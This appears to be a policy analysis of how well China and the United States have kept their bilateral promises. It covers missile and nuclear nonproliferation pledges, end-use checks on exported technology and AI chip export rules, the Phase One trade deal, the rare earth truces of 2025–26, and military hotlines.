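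The United States now mostly penalises individual sellers. Between 2009 and 2014, the Obama administration imposed proliferation sanctions on organisations in China 18 times, and it sanctioned some "serial proliferators" more than once. In 2014 a House committee was still asking for an intelligence report on Chinese support for Karl Lee, a supplier who had repeatedly made transfers to Iran. Such sanctions hurt companies that need American customers or banks, but a small broker selling to Iran may not need either.

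China kept part of what it promised. US government reports indicate that it has stopped transferring complete missile systems, the most dangerous part of the trade. But it has not kept the wider promise it made in 2000, at least if that promise included controlling its companies.

### Taiwan and the American half

China's main countercharge concerns American arms sales to Taiwan. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said these sales would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. American officials argued that the aircraft would replace ageing ones and that the 1982 promise depended on China's peaceful intentions towards Taiwan. But a sale of that size is hard to reconcile with the communiqué's limits. American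 officials would surely have called it a breach if China had treated a missile promise the same way.

The reported shipment of complete M-11s to Pakistan came that same autumn and may have been retaliation. But China had been selling Pakistan parts before the F-16 decision, so retaliation over Taiwan cannot explain the whole trade. According to the James Martin Center's analysis, the 1994 deal also left China room to resume sales of M-11 parts if it disliked American conduct over Taiwan. China could use exports to Pakistan as leverage, which gave it a reason to keep its missile promises loose.

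Washington has also relaxed the missile rules when they blocked sales it wanted to allow. The Federation of American Scientists criticised the first Trump administration for announcing that it would "reinterpret" the MTCR so that American companies could sell armed drones to countries they previously couldn't. This weakened the case for holding China to the same guidelines, though it didn't breach a promise to China. A recent white paper on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website says that a "certain country" has undermined arms control by withdrawing from agreements. Withdrawal is often lawful, so this complaint is weaker than the one about Taiwan.

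The State Department's annual review is little help in judging these American actions. It assesses other countries on both binding agreements and political promises but, by its own description, the United States only on agreements. It found full American compliance in 2024.

### Ring magnets and the 1996 pledge

In 1995 China reportedly sold Pakistan ring magnets without safeguards. The magnets are components of uranium enrichment centrifuges. IAEA inspectors could not detect the sale because they did not visit Pakistan's enrichment plant, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. The Clinton administration considered sanctions but decided they were not warranted. On 11 May 1996 China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards.

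The promise did not immediately end Chinese nuclear supplies to Pakistan. The CIA's report on the second half of 1996 still called China the "principal supplier" for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. For 1998, the American arms control agency reported only "some contacts" between Chinese organisations and the programme. In its report on early 2003, the CIA said it could not rule out continuing contacts. These reports suggest that the trade declined, though suppliers may also have become better at hiding it. It has not entirely ended. In March 2025, the Commerce Department restricted exports to a China-based company for contributing to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear work.

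### The 1997 promise on Iran

In October 1997 China promised not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. In return it wanted to buy American reactors. The United States and China had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress would not let it take effect until the president certified that China was meeting conditions on the spread of nuclear weapons.

China did much of what Washington wanted before the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement took effect. It issued nuclear export regulations in September 1997. On 16 October it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear suppliers that agrees which exports should require safeguards. Jiang then made what the *Joint U.S.-China Statement* (1997) calls the first state visit by a Chinese president in twelve years. At the summit, Bill Clinton promised to put the agreement into effect, and in January 1998 he reported to Congress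 that China had made "substantial strides".

American intelligence at first reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise on Iran. It dropped that statement from its report on the first half of 2000, and in February 2003 the CIA's director told Congress that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from the promise. The evidence that later became public mostly concerned companies. In 2009, for example, a Shanghai company used an agent in Taiwan to order 108 Swiss-made pressure gauges, which could be used in centrifuges, for transfer to Iran. The IAEA later investigated whether another Chinese company had supplied Iran with French-made valves. The company denied doing so.

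Inspectors could also miss a secret transfer for years. The IAEA did not discover until 2003 that China had sent Iran 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991, though that shipment came before the promise.

The Chinese government seems to have largely kept the 1997 promise, since official American reports indicate that it stopped taking a direct part in nuclear proliferation. It had less control over companies. The promise also covered only "new" work, so China could present later work as part of an older project.

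### The reactors at Chashma

China used a loophole in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules to supply Pakistan with a reactor. The group's members agree not to export reactors to countries like Pakistan unless the IAEA safeguards all their nuclear facilities, but the rules exempted existing contracts. China applied to join in 2004, and on 5 May, shortly before the group decided on its application, it signed a contract to build a second reactor at Chashma. The Bush administration supported China's membership despite objections in Congress.

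In 2008 China agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. American officials said China would need an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group and that the United States would vote against one. China's Foreign Ministry replied in 2010 that the new reactors were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan. The United States accepts this defence only for the first two reactors at Chashma, but China has now agreed to build five there.

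Both governments discussed the reactor projects openly, so detecting them required no spies or satellites. China faced almost no consequences. In March 2011 an American official called the reactors "inconsistent" with China's obligations but also expressed support for Pakistan's energy needs. Two months later, American officials did not publicly raise the dispute at the main annual US-China dialogue. In 2015 the United States renewed its own nuclear cooperation agreement with China.

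China says it places the reactors themselves under IAEA safeguards. If so, building them does not break the 1996 pledge, which covered facilities without safeguards, though it may break the Nuclear Suppliers Group's stricter rule. The United States was also in a weak position to object, because in 2008 it had persuaded the group to exempt India, Pakistan's rival, from the same rule.

### Why the nuclear promises held better

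China may have kept its nuclear promises better than its missile promises because the nuclear ones were specific, an outside agency monitored them, and China wanted American reactors. The cases support some of these reasons more strongly than others.

| Promise | Wording | Main witnesses | What China wanted | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect the MTCR (1992, 1994) | Unclear about the M-11 | American intelligence | An end to sanctions | Sales to Pakistan continued |
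| No help with nuclear-capable missiles (2000) | Exact range and payload | American intelligence | Satellite launches | Companies kept selling parts |
| No help to unsafeguarded nuclear sites (1996) | Fairly clear | American intelligence | No sanctions, then reactor trade | Help declined, with some later cases |
| No new nuclear work with Iran (1997) | Clear except for "new" | American intelligence, later the IAEA | Reactor trade | State projects ended, but some companies sold parts |
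| No reactors for Pakistan without full safeguards (2004) | Clear except for old contracts | Anyone | Membership, which it received at once | China built more reactors |

How specifically a promise was worded explains little about whether China kept it. The 2000 missile pledge gave exact figures for range and payload, yet Chinese companies went on supplying missile parts. The rule on reactor exports was also clear, but China cited an older agreement to avoid applying it.

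The IAEA played a limited role. Its inspectors could not see the most important Pakistani sites, and American intelligence did most of the detection of both missile and nuclear exports. Inspectors helped trace purchases in Iran after 2003, but there is no equivalent inspection system for missile exports. Detection also did not always stop China, which built the reactors at Chashma even though everyone could see them.

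The reactor trade is the clearest case of China acting before it received the benefit. The United States withheld the trade for more than twelve years, and China changed its laws, joined the Zangger Committee and gave up new nuclear work in Iran before Clinton certified the agreement. With missiles, the United States repeatedly lifted or waived sanctions in return for a promise, before it could know whether China would keep it. The exception was the satellite ban of 2001, which was still in force when China issued its long-delayed regulations. After Clinton certified the reactor agreement, the United States had less to withhold, and it came to doubt China's promise on Iran. China agreed to build the disputed reactors in Pakistan only after it had also joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

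Other explanations are also plausible. A government can control a few state nuclear corporations more easily than the many companies that sell metals, chemicals and gauges for missiles. China had also joined a binding nuclear treaty, while no comparable treaty covered missiles. And Pakistan may have needed less nuclear help by the late 1990s because it had already received so much. Five cases are too few to separate these causes. The timing does suggest that withholding a benefit until China acted could get it to pass new laws and end state projects. But neither this approach nor repeated sanctions have made Beijing police its exporters reliably.

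## Technology trade: end-use checks, technology transfer and rare earths

The missile and nuclear promises concerned technology leaving China. Washington has also sought assurances about American technology entering China, namely that Chinese buyers would use it as they had declared and that Chinese officials would not press foreign companies to hand it over. In 2025 the two governments turned to a cruder bargain, in which each lets the other buy things it cannot easily do without.

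### Visits to Chinese buyers

The US Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In an end-use check, its officials visit a buyer to confirm that a product is where the buyer said it would be and that the buyer is using it as declared. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to make these visits in China, so the checks are the closest precedent for inspecting AI data centres there.

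The end-use checks began after Bill Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998, and most of the early ones were on high-performance computers. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the hundredth check, the commerce secretary, Norman Mineta, called it a good sign of cooperation, but reaching that number had taken more than two years. *Export Controls* (2004), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, reported that the department had approved 26,340 dual-use licences worldwide in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. About 7,400 were for countries of concern such as China, India and Russia, and officials had checked few of those.

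For years, China frustrated American teams that visited to check how exported technology was being used, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In April 2004 the U.S. Department of Commerce and China's Commerce Ministry agreed on procedures for the visits and on a way to raise problems. The department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) predicted that the agreement would allow more high-technology exports to China, so Beijing had something to gain from letting inspectors in. That October, Under Secretary Kenneth Juster said the visits had become more routine.

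In 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007), which runs the department's export controls, gave the Chinese ministry a larger role in the process. For most licensed sales worth more than $50,000, American exporters had to obtain a statement about the end user from the ministry. The bureau also created a list of "validated end-users", approved buyers who could receive certain goods without a licence for each sale.

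Under the arrangement, American officials needed the ministry to schedule visits, so the ministry could block a check by not answering, without having to refuse it. Washington had no set response when this happened.

### The sixty-day deadlines

When Washington adopted a response on 7 October 2022, it already had two lists of foreign companies. A company goes on the Unverified List when American officials cannot confirm that it is a legitimate and reliable buyer. Its American suppliers can no longer use exemptions from licensing, and they need a written statement from it before making even those sales that do not require a licence. The Entity List is a trade blacklist. Suppliers need a licence to sell a listed company the goods its entry specifies, and the government often refuses to grant one.

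The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) made a foreign government's "sustained lack of cooperation" with end-use checks a reason to blacklist a company, even if the company itself had done nothing wrong. The bureau also added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies, and removed nine that it had verified.

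A policy memorandum set the deadlines. If a government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after the request, the bureau starts adding the company to the Unverified List, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022). After another 60 days, it starts blacklisting the company. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* notes that the second period began at once for companies already on the Unverified List, so China had until early December to let officials visit them. A committee of several departments can add a company to the blacklist by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

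Checks soon went ahead. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* reports that the Commerce Department removed 27 organisations from the Unverified List after verifying them. At the same time, it blacklisted dozens of Chinese technology companies, including Yangtze Memory, though American officials also had other complaints about Yangtze Memory.

End-use checks are one of the better examples of enforcement between the two governments. Washington took eight years to make a formal finding on the M-11 missiles, but for end-use checks it had to establish only that 60 days had passed without a visit. Unlike the fentanyl tariff, the penalty also fell on companies that could do something about the problem, since they wanted American parts and could press the ministry to cooperate. The ministry could then easily remove the threat by arranging a visit.

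The deadlines got American officials access to buyers' sites, but their visits can still miss diversion. The ministry knows about each visit in advance and could warn the buyer. A buyer that had diverted a room-sized machine would struggle to bring it back in time, but one that had lent out a few crates of chips might manage it. Officials also visit only the buyers they know about, which excludes most smugglers.

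### Advanced AI chips

*Xi-Trump September Summit* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent, had bought "meaningful volumes" of Nvidia's H200 AI chips by September 2026. There seems to be no public count of the end-use checks American officials have made on such chips in China, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 2004 understanding works for these chips.

American attention has largely moved to chips outside China. In 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought many Nvidia chips. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes this as part of a wider investigation into foreign companies suspected of diverting chips to China.

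Chinese companies can also use chips abroad without moving them. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting overseas data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. If the forecast is roughly right, renting would supply more than four times as much computing power as smuggling. End-use checks are useless against renting, because an inspector in Malaysia could find every chip in its declared rack while engineers in Beijing used them all remotely.

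On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at both problems. It requires licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere in the world will also need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. To enforce this part, officials will need to know who a data centre's customers are. That will be harder than tracking computers, because customers can conceal their identity by using a subsidiary or a reseller.

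### Promises not to force technology transfer

American companies have long complained that China makes them give up technology in return for access to its market. A carmaker, for example, may need a Chinese partner and several permits, and an official may hint, without putting anything in writing, that the permits will come faster if the partner receives the designs.

In its 2018 report, the US Trade Representative counted at least eight occasions since 2010 on which China had promised not to make technology transfer a condition of market access. The repetition suggests that American officials didn't think the earlier promises had worked, though it doesn't prove that China broke them. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) says American officials and companies had spent 15 years trying to resolve their concerns about Chinese industrial practices, and that Chinese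 officials were mostly unwilling even to acknowledge those concerns.

Because China denied pressuring foreign companies to transfer technology, it could promise to stop without giving anything up. Compliance was also hard to check, because the best witnesses were the companies under pressure, and they could lose their permits if they complained publicly. China probably did not keep the promise, at least if it covered informal pressure by local officials, but there is much less public evidence on this than on commercial hacking.

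The United States then used the trade representative's 2018 findings to impose tariffs of 7.5 to 25 percent on about $370 billion of Chinese imports under Section 301, an American law against unfair foreign trade practices. China put its own tariffs on $110 billion of American trade. In May 2019 the trade representative accused China of retreating from commitments made during the talks, and raised the rate on one large group of goods from 10 to 25 percent. The two governments announced a deal that December.

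### The Phase One deal

Trump and Liu He, then a Chinese vice-premier, signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020. In form it was much stronger than most promises between the two countries, because both governments signed a single detailed text. *United States and China Reach Phase One Trade Agreement* (2019), from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), had called it "historic and enforceable".

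The intellectual property chapter filled some of the gaps in the 2015 hacking agreement. It defined trade secret theft to include electronic intrusions and leaks by government officials. It also required a rival to prove that it had not stolen a secret if the owner could show that the rival had the opportunity to obtain it and was using materially the same information. The owner would not have to trace the theft, but would still have to bring a case, usually in a Chinese court.

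The technology transfer chapter prohibited formal and informal pressure, including conditions attached to licences and approvals. This was better drafted than a general promise, but it did not make the pressure easier to detect.

The purchase targets were easy to check. China agreed to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at its 2017 rate. The increase was to include $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products. According to the Congressional Research Service, China met about 57 percent of its total commitment.

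That figure makes the result look better than it was. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) puts the total commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, so China bought about $318 billion. That is less than the roughly $335 billion it would have bought at the 2017 rate, which is the commitment minus the extra $200 billion. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics who tracked the purchases, also concluded that China bought none of the extra $200 billion.

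The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, since it disrupted trade and travel within weeks of the signing. China was also diversifying its suppliers of food and energy by choice. The targets were probably unrealistic from the start, but China accepted them. Anyone could follow the shortfall month by month in published trade figures, but this did not reduce it.

The dispute procedure gave the two sides 90 days to settle a complaint, after which either could take "proportionate" action. The agreement did not specify what that action could be, and no judge or arbitrator was involved, so the complaining government decided for itself what was proportionate. There is no public sign that Washington ever took a complaint through to a penalty. It had little left to threaten, because most of the 2018 tariffs stayed in place whether or not China bought the goods.

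On 24 October 2025, nearly four years after the purchase period ended, the US trade representative opened an investigation into whether China had kept the agreement. In the notice, the trade representative alleges failures on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and financial services, but gives figures only for purchases and asks the public for concrete examples of the other failures. The investigation began six days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in South Korea, so it was probably meant at least partly as a bargaining tool. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 account records no result.

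The United States carried out its main promise. It suspended a planned tariff on one large group of Chinese goods, and in February 2020 it halved an existing 15 percent tariff on another. In 2024 it added tariffs of 25 to 100 percent on some goods, including electric vehicles and semiconductors, after another review of the practices that had started the dispute.

### Geneva, London and Busan

Rare earths are a group of metals used in magnets, motors, electronics and weapons. China dominates their processing and the production of some other minerals. For example, it produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls. In April 2025, as Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths.

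The two governments then made three truces in less than six months.

| Truce | What the United States gave | What China gave | What strained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points | Cut its tariffs by the same amount and agreed to lift other retaliation | Slow Chinese licences for rare earths; new American limits on chip-design software |
| London, June 2025 | Lifted the limits on chip-design software | Agreed to approve rare earth licences | An American blacklist rule in September; wider Chinese rare earth controls in October |
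| Busan, October 2025 | Suspended the blacklist rule for a year and lowered tariffs | Suspended the October controls for a year and promised rare earth licences and soybean purchases | Complaints about rare earth supplies; the American chip rule of November 2026 |

Each side soon accused the other of bad faith. On 30 May 2025, less than three weeks after the Geneva agreement, Trump said China had "totally violated" it. American factories were running short of magnets because Chinese officials were approving licences slowly. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the United States was the one breaking the agreement, citing the limits on chip-design software, a warning that using Huawei's AI chips might break American law, and the cancellation of Chinese students' visas. The Geneva joint statement mentioned none of these, but China had expected a truce to stop new restrictions, and most American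 officials would have been troubled by similar measures from China.

The London truce nearly collapsed in the same way. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. This closed a loophole that let blacklisted companies buy through subsidiaries, but it also greatly increased the number of Chinese companies under restriction during the truce. Ten days later China announced much wider rare earth controls. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that the new controls also covered certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology.

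At Busan each government suspended its latest measure for a year. Under the terms listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. The United States would cut its fentanyl tariff and extend some exemptions from its older tariffs. Within a month, it extended 178 exemptions to November 2026 (USTR 2025).

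The White House claimed the general licences meant the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls imposed since 2023. China's measures were narrower, as they were with fentanyl chemicals. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) says the ban on sales of dual-use goods to American military users stayed in force throughout. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) says China also suspended a ban on selling such goods to 16 American organisations, but exporters still have to apply for permission to supply them.

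### Complaints and extensions in 2026

The Busan truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, the day before Xi's talks with Trump in Washington, Scott Bessent announced that the two sides had extended it to 10 January 2027. He told Fox News they were exploring "a bigger deal" (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry confirmed the extension and said it would give both sides room to evaluate how they had carried out the arrangement (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026).

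Bessent said China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on a separate pledge, made in May 2026, to buy other farm products. On 6 November he and Jamieson Greer pressed He Lifeng to carry out the Busan commitments "fully and immediately", in the words of Newsroom America's *Bessent Presses China's He Lifeng on Full, Immediate Implementation of Busan Arrangement* (2026). The most specific complaint came from an unnamed American official, who told the *Financial Times* in September that China had delivered only two thirds of the rare earths it had promised. The Taiwanese news story *美官員嚴詞施壓北京落實釜山協議 稀土與農產承諾跳票恐重燃貿易戰火* (曾, 2026) repeats the figure and adds that supplies did not improve after Bessent complained. Outsiders can't check that figure because the published Busan terms contain no tonnage for rare earths.

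China answered that it was open to buying more farm goods if both sides made planned reciprocal tariff cuts, according to The Korea Times' *US urged Beijing to implement commitments of Busan trade deal, Treasury says* (2026). The White House had described the farm purchases as a commitment for 2026 onwards, but China was treating at least some further purchases as conditional on the tariff cuts, which had not happened yet.

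Some of the American suspicion has proved premature. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), a Heritage Foundation brief from September, cited late soybean purchases and a report that a deal for Boeing aircraft was falling apart as "growing evidence" that China was not upholding its commitments. Two weeks later, Bessent said the soybean purchases were on track. In November, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, Boeing's biggest order from a Chinese airline since 2017.

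China's main accusation concerns the chip rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Foreign Ministry said the rule went against the two sides' "common understandings" and amounted to economic coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

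On a narrow reading, the United States did not break any commitment, because its half of the published Busan terms mentions only the suspension of the September 2025 blacklist rule and contains no promise to refrain from new chip controls. On a broader reading, which Gupta shares, the bargain was that Washington would hold off on major export controls while China kept supplying minerals. The new chip rule is hard to reconcile with that bargain. It requires data centres in other countries to get permission from Washington, much as China's rare earth controls of October 2025 required some foreign manufacturers to get Beijing's permission to export products containing traces of Chinese minerals. American officials condemned those controls for reaching into other countries' trade.

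The administration was divided, so the rule may not reflect a single decision to test the truce. Earlier that month, Bessent had challenged the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip sales. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices" and was being patient. That is a generous response to a rival's breach, but it also suits Beijing when retaliation would hurt China.

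China did not immediately retaliate. On 24 November, three days before its pause of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to expire, it extended the pause to 27 January 2027.

### Why the truces survive

The truces have survived a good deal of cheating, or at least conduct that the other side regards as cheating. One reason is speed. Suppose a government gains an extra g a day by cheating and the other side takes d days to respond by ending the exchange. If the exchange is worth b a day to the cheater, and would stay suspended for N days, cheating pays only if:

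g × d > b × N

Suppose cheating brings in five times the daily value of the exchange. If the other side responds in ten days, as China did in October 2025, the cheater gains the equivalent of 50 days of trade and loses overall if trade is then suspended for longer than that. If the response takes a year, the suspension would have to last more than five years to deter cheating. The missile promises were closer to the second case. With rare earths and chips, a government can see a shortage or read a new rule almost immediately and respond with an order of its own.

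The expiry dates also help, because each suspension ends unless the government renews it, so either government can punish the other by letting one lapse. The Straits Times points out that Beijing could have retaliated for the chip rule this way, by letting the gallium pause expire rather than announcing a new restriction. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University calls this a "re-escalation switch". The United States has kept similar options. In December 2025 it found that China's policies on older types of chips justified tariffs, then proposed a rate of zero until June 2027.

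Ending an exchange also hurts the government that ends it, so each side can get away with breaches small enough that the other still prefers the deal to no deal. If China is delivering two thirds of the promised rare earths, Washington has reason to complain about the missing third, but cancelling the deal would put the other two thirds at risk. Likewise, if China retaliated over the chip rule, it could lose the H200 chips it is still allowed to buy.

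Both governments seem to know roughly where that point is. Gupta lists a series of American measures outside the main export controls, including federal bans on new Chinese drones, internet routers and power inverters. He thinks American officials used the communications regulator partly to avoid provoking China. On 5 August 2026 China responded with similar measures, tightening controls on drone parts, blacklisting an American testing laboratory and ending its use of American agencies to inspect factories for its product-safety certificates. None of these measures affected rare earths. Tariffs have also stayed within the 20 percent ceiling the two sides had agreed. The Supreme Court struck down some American tariffs, and Washington is replacing them with a 12.5 percent tariff and a proposed 7.5 percent one, which together total exactly 20 percent.

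Under Phase One, by contrast, neither side could quickly withdraw something the other badly needed, because China's purchases were spread over two years and most American tariffs stayed in place regardless. Nobody could see breaches of the technology transfer provisions when they happened, either.

Politics may also help explain why the truces survived. Xi wants calm abroad before a party congress in 2027. Trump's party lost heavily in the November midterm elections, including in farm states, and he wants China to buy more crops. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who said that farm trade is relatively easy to advance, which makes it a good way to show results. But these motives were weaker in 2025, when the governments twice came close to ending a truce and repaired it within weeks each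 time. Mutual dependence was already strong then, so it probably explains more of the truces' survival.

The exchange may not last, because whichever government first no longer needs the other's supplies will have less reason to keep its side. Harding cites analysts who give the United States 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If they are right, American chips will be worth much less to Beijing by about 2029. Washington is looking for minerals elsewhere, and signed agreements on them with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand in the same week as the Busan deal.

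## Military conduct, hotlines and the 1998 missile-targeting pledge

The trade truces survive partly because each government can quickly withhold something the other needs. The two armed forces buy nothing from each other, so a government with a grievance against the other's military has little to withhold except communication. China has repeatedly withheld it, often just when American officials most wanted to talk. The direct line for AI incidents, agreed in September 2026, is also a promise to communicate, so either government could withhold it in the same way.

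### Where the missiles point

On 27 June 1998, in Beijing, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Clinton had made a similar deal with Russia in 1994. China had wanted a stronger promise, that neither country would ever use nuclear weapons first. The United States refused because its allies rely partly on the threat that it might use them first, so the two countries agreed only to the targeting pledge.

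A long-range missile flies to coordinates held in its guidance computer. After the deal with Russia, the United States aimed its land-based missiles at points in the open ocean. Crews could switch them back to wartime targets within minutes. China had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States, and it kept them unfuelled, with the warheads stored separately. A Chinese crew would have needed hours to prepare a launch, and entering the target would have been one of the shorter steps.

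Neither country could observe whether the other kept the 1998 targeting pledge. Satellites can photograph a silo but can't detect the coordinates stored inside the missile. An inspector would have had to examine the guidance software, which neither military would have allowed, and the crew could have changed the target again soon after the inspection. Years of monitoring would not help, because the chance of catching any single breach is close to zero. Both countries' compliance is therefore rated "unknown", and neither could punish the other for a breach it couldn't detect.

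The pledge changed very little. The main practical benefit of such a pledge is that a missile launched by accident would fall into the sea. American land-based missiles were already aimed there under the Russian deal, and a Chinese missile without a warhead could not have caused a nuclear disaster. The pledge was more useful politically, because India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the month before and Clinton and Jiang wanted to look restrained by comparison.

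The accident argument is stronger today. China has built hundreds of silos for solid-fuelled missiles, which need no fuelling before launch, and the Pentagon believes it has loaded some of them. In January 2022 China, the United States and the three other nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty said that none of their weapons were targeted at one another or at any other state. Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin did not repeat this in the declaration they issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they said only that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and that their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The omission doesn't cancel the older pledge. The new promise is at least easier to check, since outsiders can see whether the dialogue takes place.

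### Meetings, a telephone and rules for encounters

American ships and aircraft regularly patrol near China's coast, and Chinese ones go out to meet them. The two governments disagree about whether the patrols should happen. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity up to 200 nautical miles from its shores, while the United States says the freedoms of the high seas apply there. Their agreements try to prevent accidents without addressing this dispute.

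The oldest of these agreements is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries' defence chiefs signed in January 1998. It commits officers from both sides to meet regularly about safety at sea, but it sets no rules for encounters between their forces and creates no emergency hotline.

In 2008 the two defence ministries added a secure telephone link, or hotline. One side has to request a call and the two then arrange a time, so a minister can't use it to reach the other immediately. The side receiving the request can refuse by not replying, much as China's Commerce Ministry could block an end-use check by not scheduling it.

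Two memoranda followed in November 2014. The one on notifying major military activities is weaker than its title suggests. It covers defence policy announcements, such as white papers, and invitations to observe exercises, and much of it is voluntary. It does not require either side to give notice of missile tests. China voluntarily warned Washington before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, its first such test there in 44 years.

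The other memorandum sets rules for encounters at sea and in the air, mostly drawn from existing international practice. Ships should keep a safe distance and avoid pointing weapons at each other. Under an annex of September 2015, pilots should keep a safe separation and even refrain from rude gestures, but the annex does not define safe separation in metres. A second annex from that month covers the use of the telephone link in a crisis. None of this is legally binding, and the rules apply only to the armed forces, not to the coast guard and maritime militia that China often uses in disputed waters.

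### When the talking stopped

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The maritime agreement, then three years old, included no phone number to call. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, yet for hours he struggled to get anyone in authority to respond.

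The presidential hotline, set up in 1998, also did not guarantee that the leaders would talk in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington said was a mistake, Jiang did not take Clinton's call for several days.

The two governments eventually discussed the collision in September 2001, at a special session under the maritime agreement. Meanwhile, the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had cut back most contacts with the Chinese military. The United States was thus responsible for one of the longest interruptions in these contacts, although Washington tends to describe itself as the side that always wants to talk.

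| Began | Trigger | Who cut contacts | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American bombing of the embassy in Belgrade | China | 8 months |
| April 2001 | Collision near Hainan | United States | 20 months, with some contacts restored earlier |
| October 2008 | American arms sale to Taiwan | China | 4 months |
| January 2010 | American arms sale to Taiwan | China | 9 months |
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China | 15 months |

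These interruptions add up to about a sixth of the time between May 1999 and November 2026. Each one followed a serious dispute, when the risk of a clash was probably higher than usual, so the channel was likely less useful than if the same interruptions had come at random.

In August 2022 China cancelled talks between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement, and suspended counternarcotics work. It kept the telephone link but often ignored requests to use it. In the best-known case, on 4 February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, minutes after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. China declined, and its defence ministry later said this was because the United States had not created a suitable atmosphere for a conversation.

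The balloon incident was a poor test of the line's value in an emergency, because nobody had died and neither side was about to attack. The two countries' diplomats also had other ways to communicate, and the most senior of them met in Munich two weeks later. The refusal is more worrying as a sign of how China might behave after a fatal collision.

American sanctions were another obstacle to talks between the defence ministers. In March 2023 China appointed Li Shangfu as defence minister. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over Chinese purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing said it would be hard for him to meet Austin while the sanctions remained. Washington did not lift them, though it made a similar concession to restart work on fentanyl. Ministerial talks resumed only after Beijing had replaced Li.

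Military calls have sometimes worked well. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, in October 2020 and January 2021, and Li took both calls. American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack, and Milley assured Li that none was coming. China may have accepted these calls but not the one in 2023 because Milley was offering reassurance it wanted, whereas a call about the balloon would have required Wei to explain an embarrassing episode.

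### What the Pentagon counted

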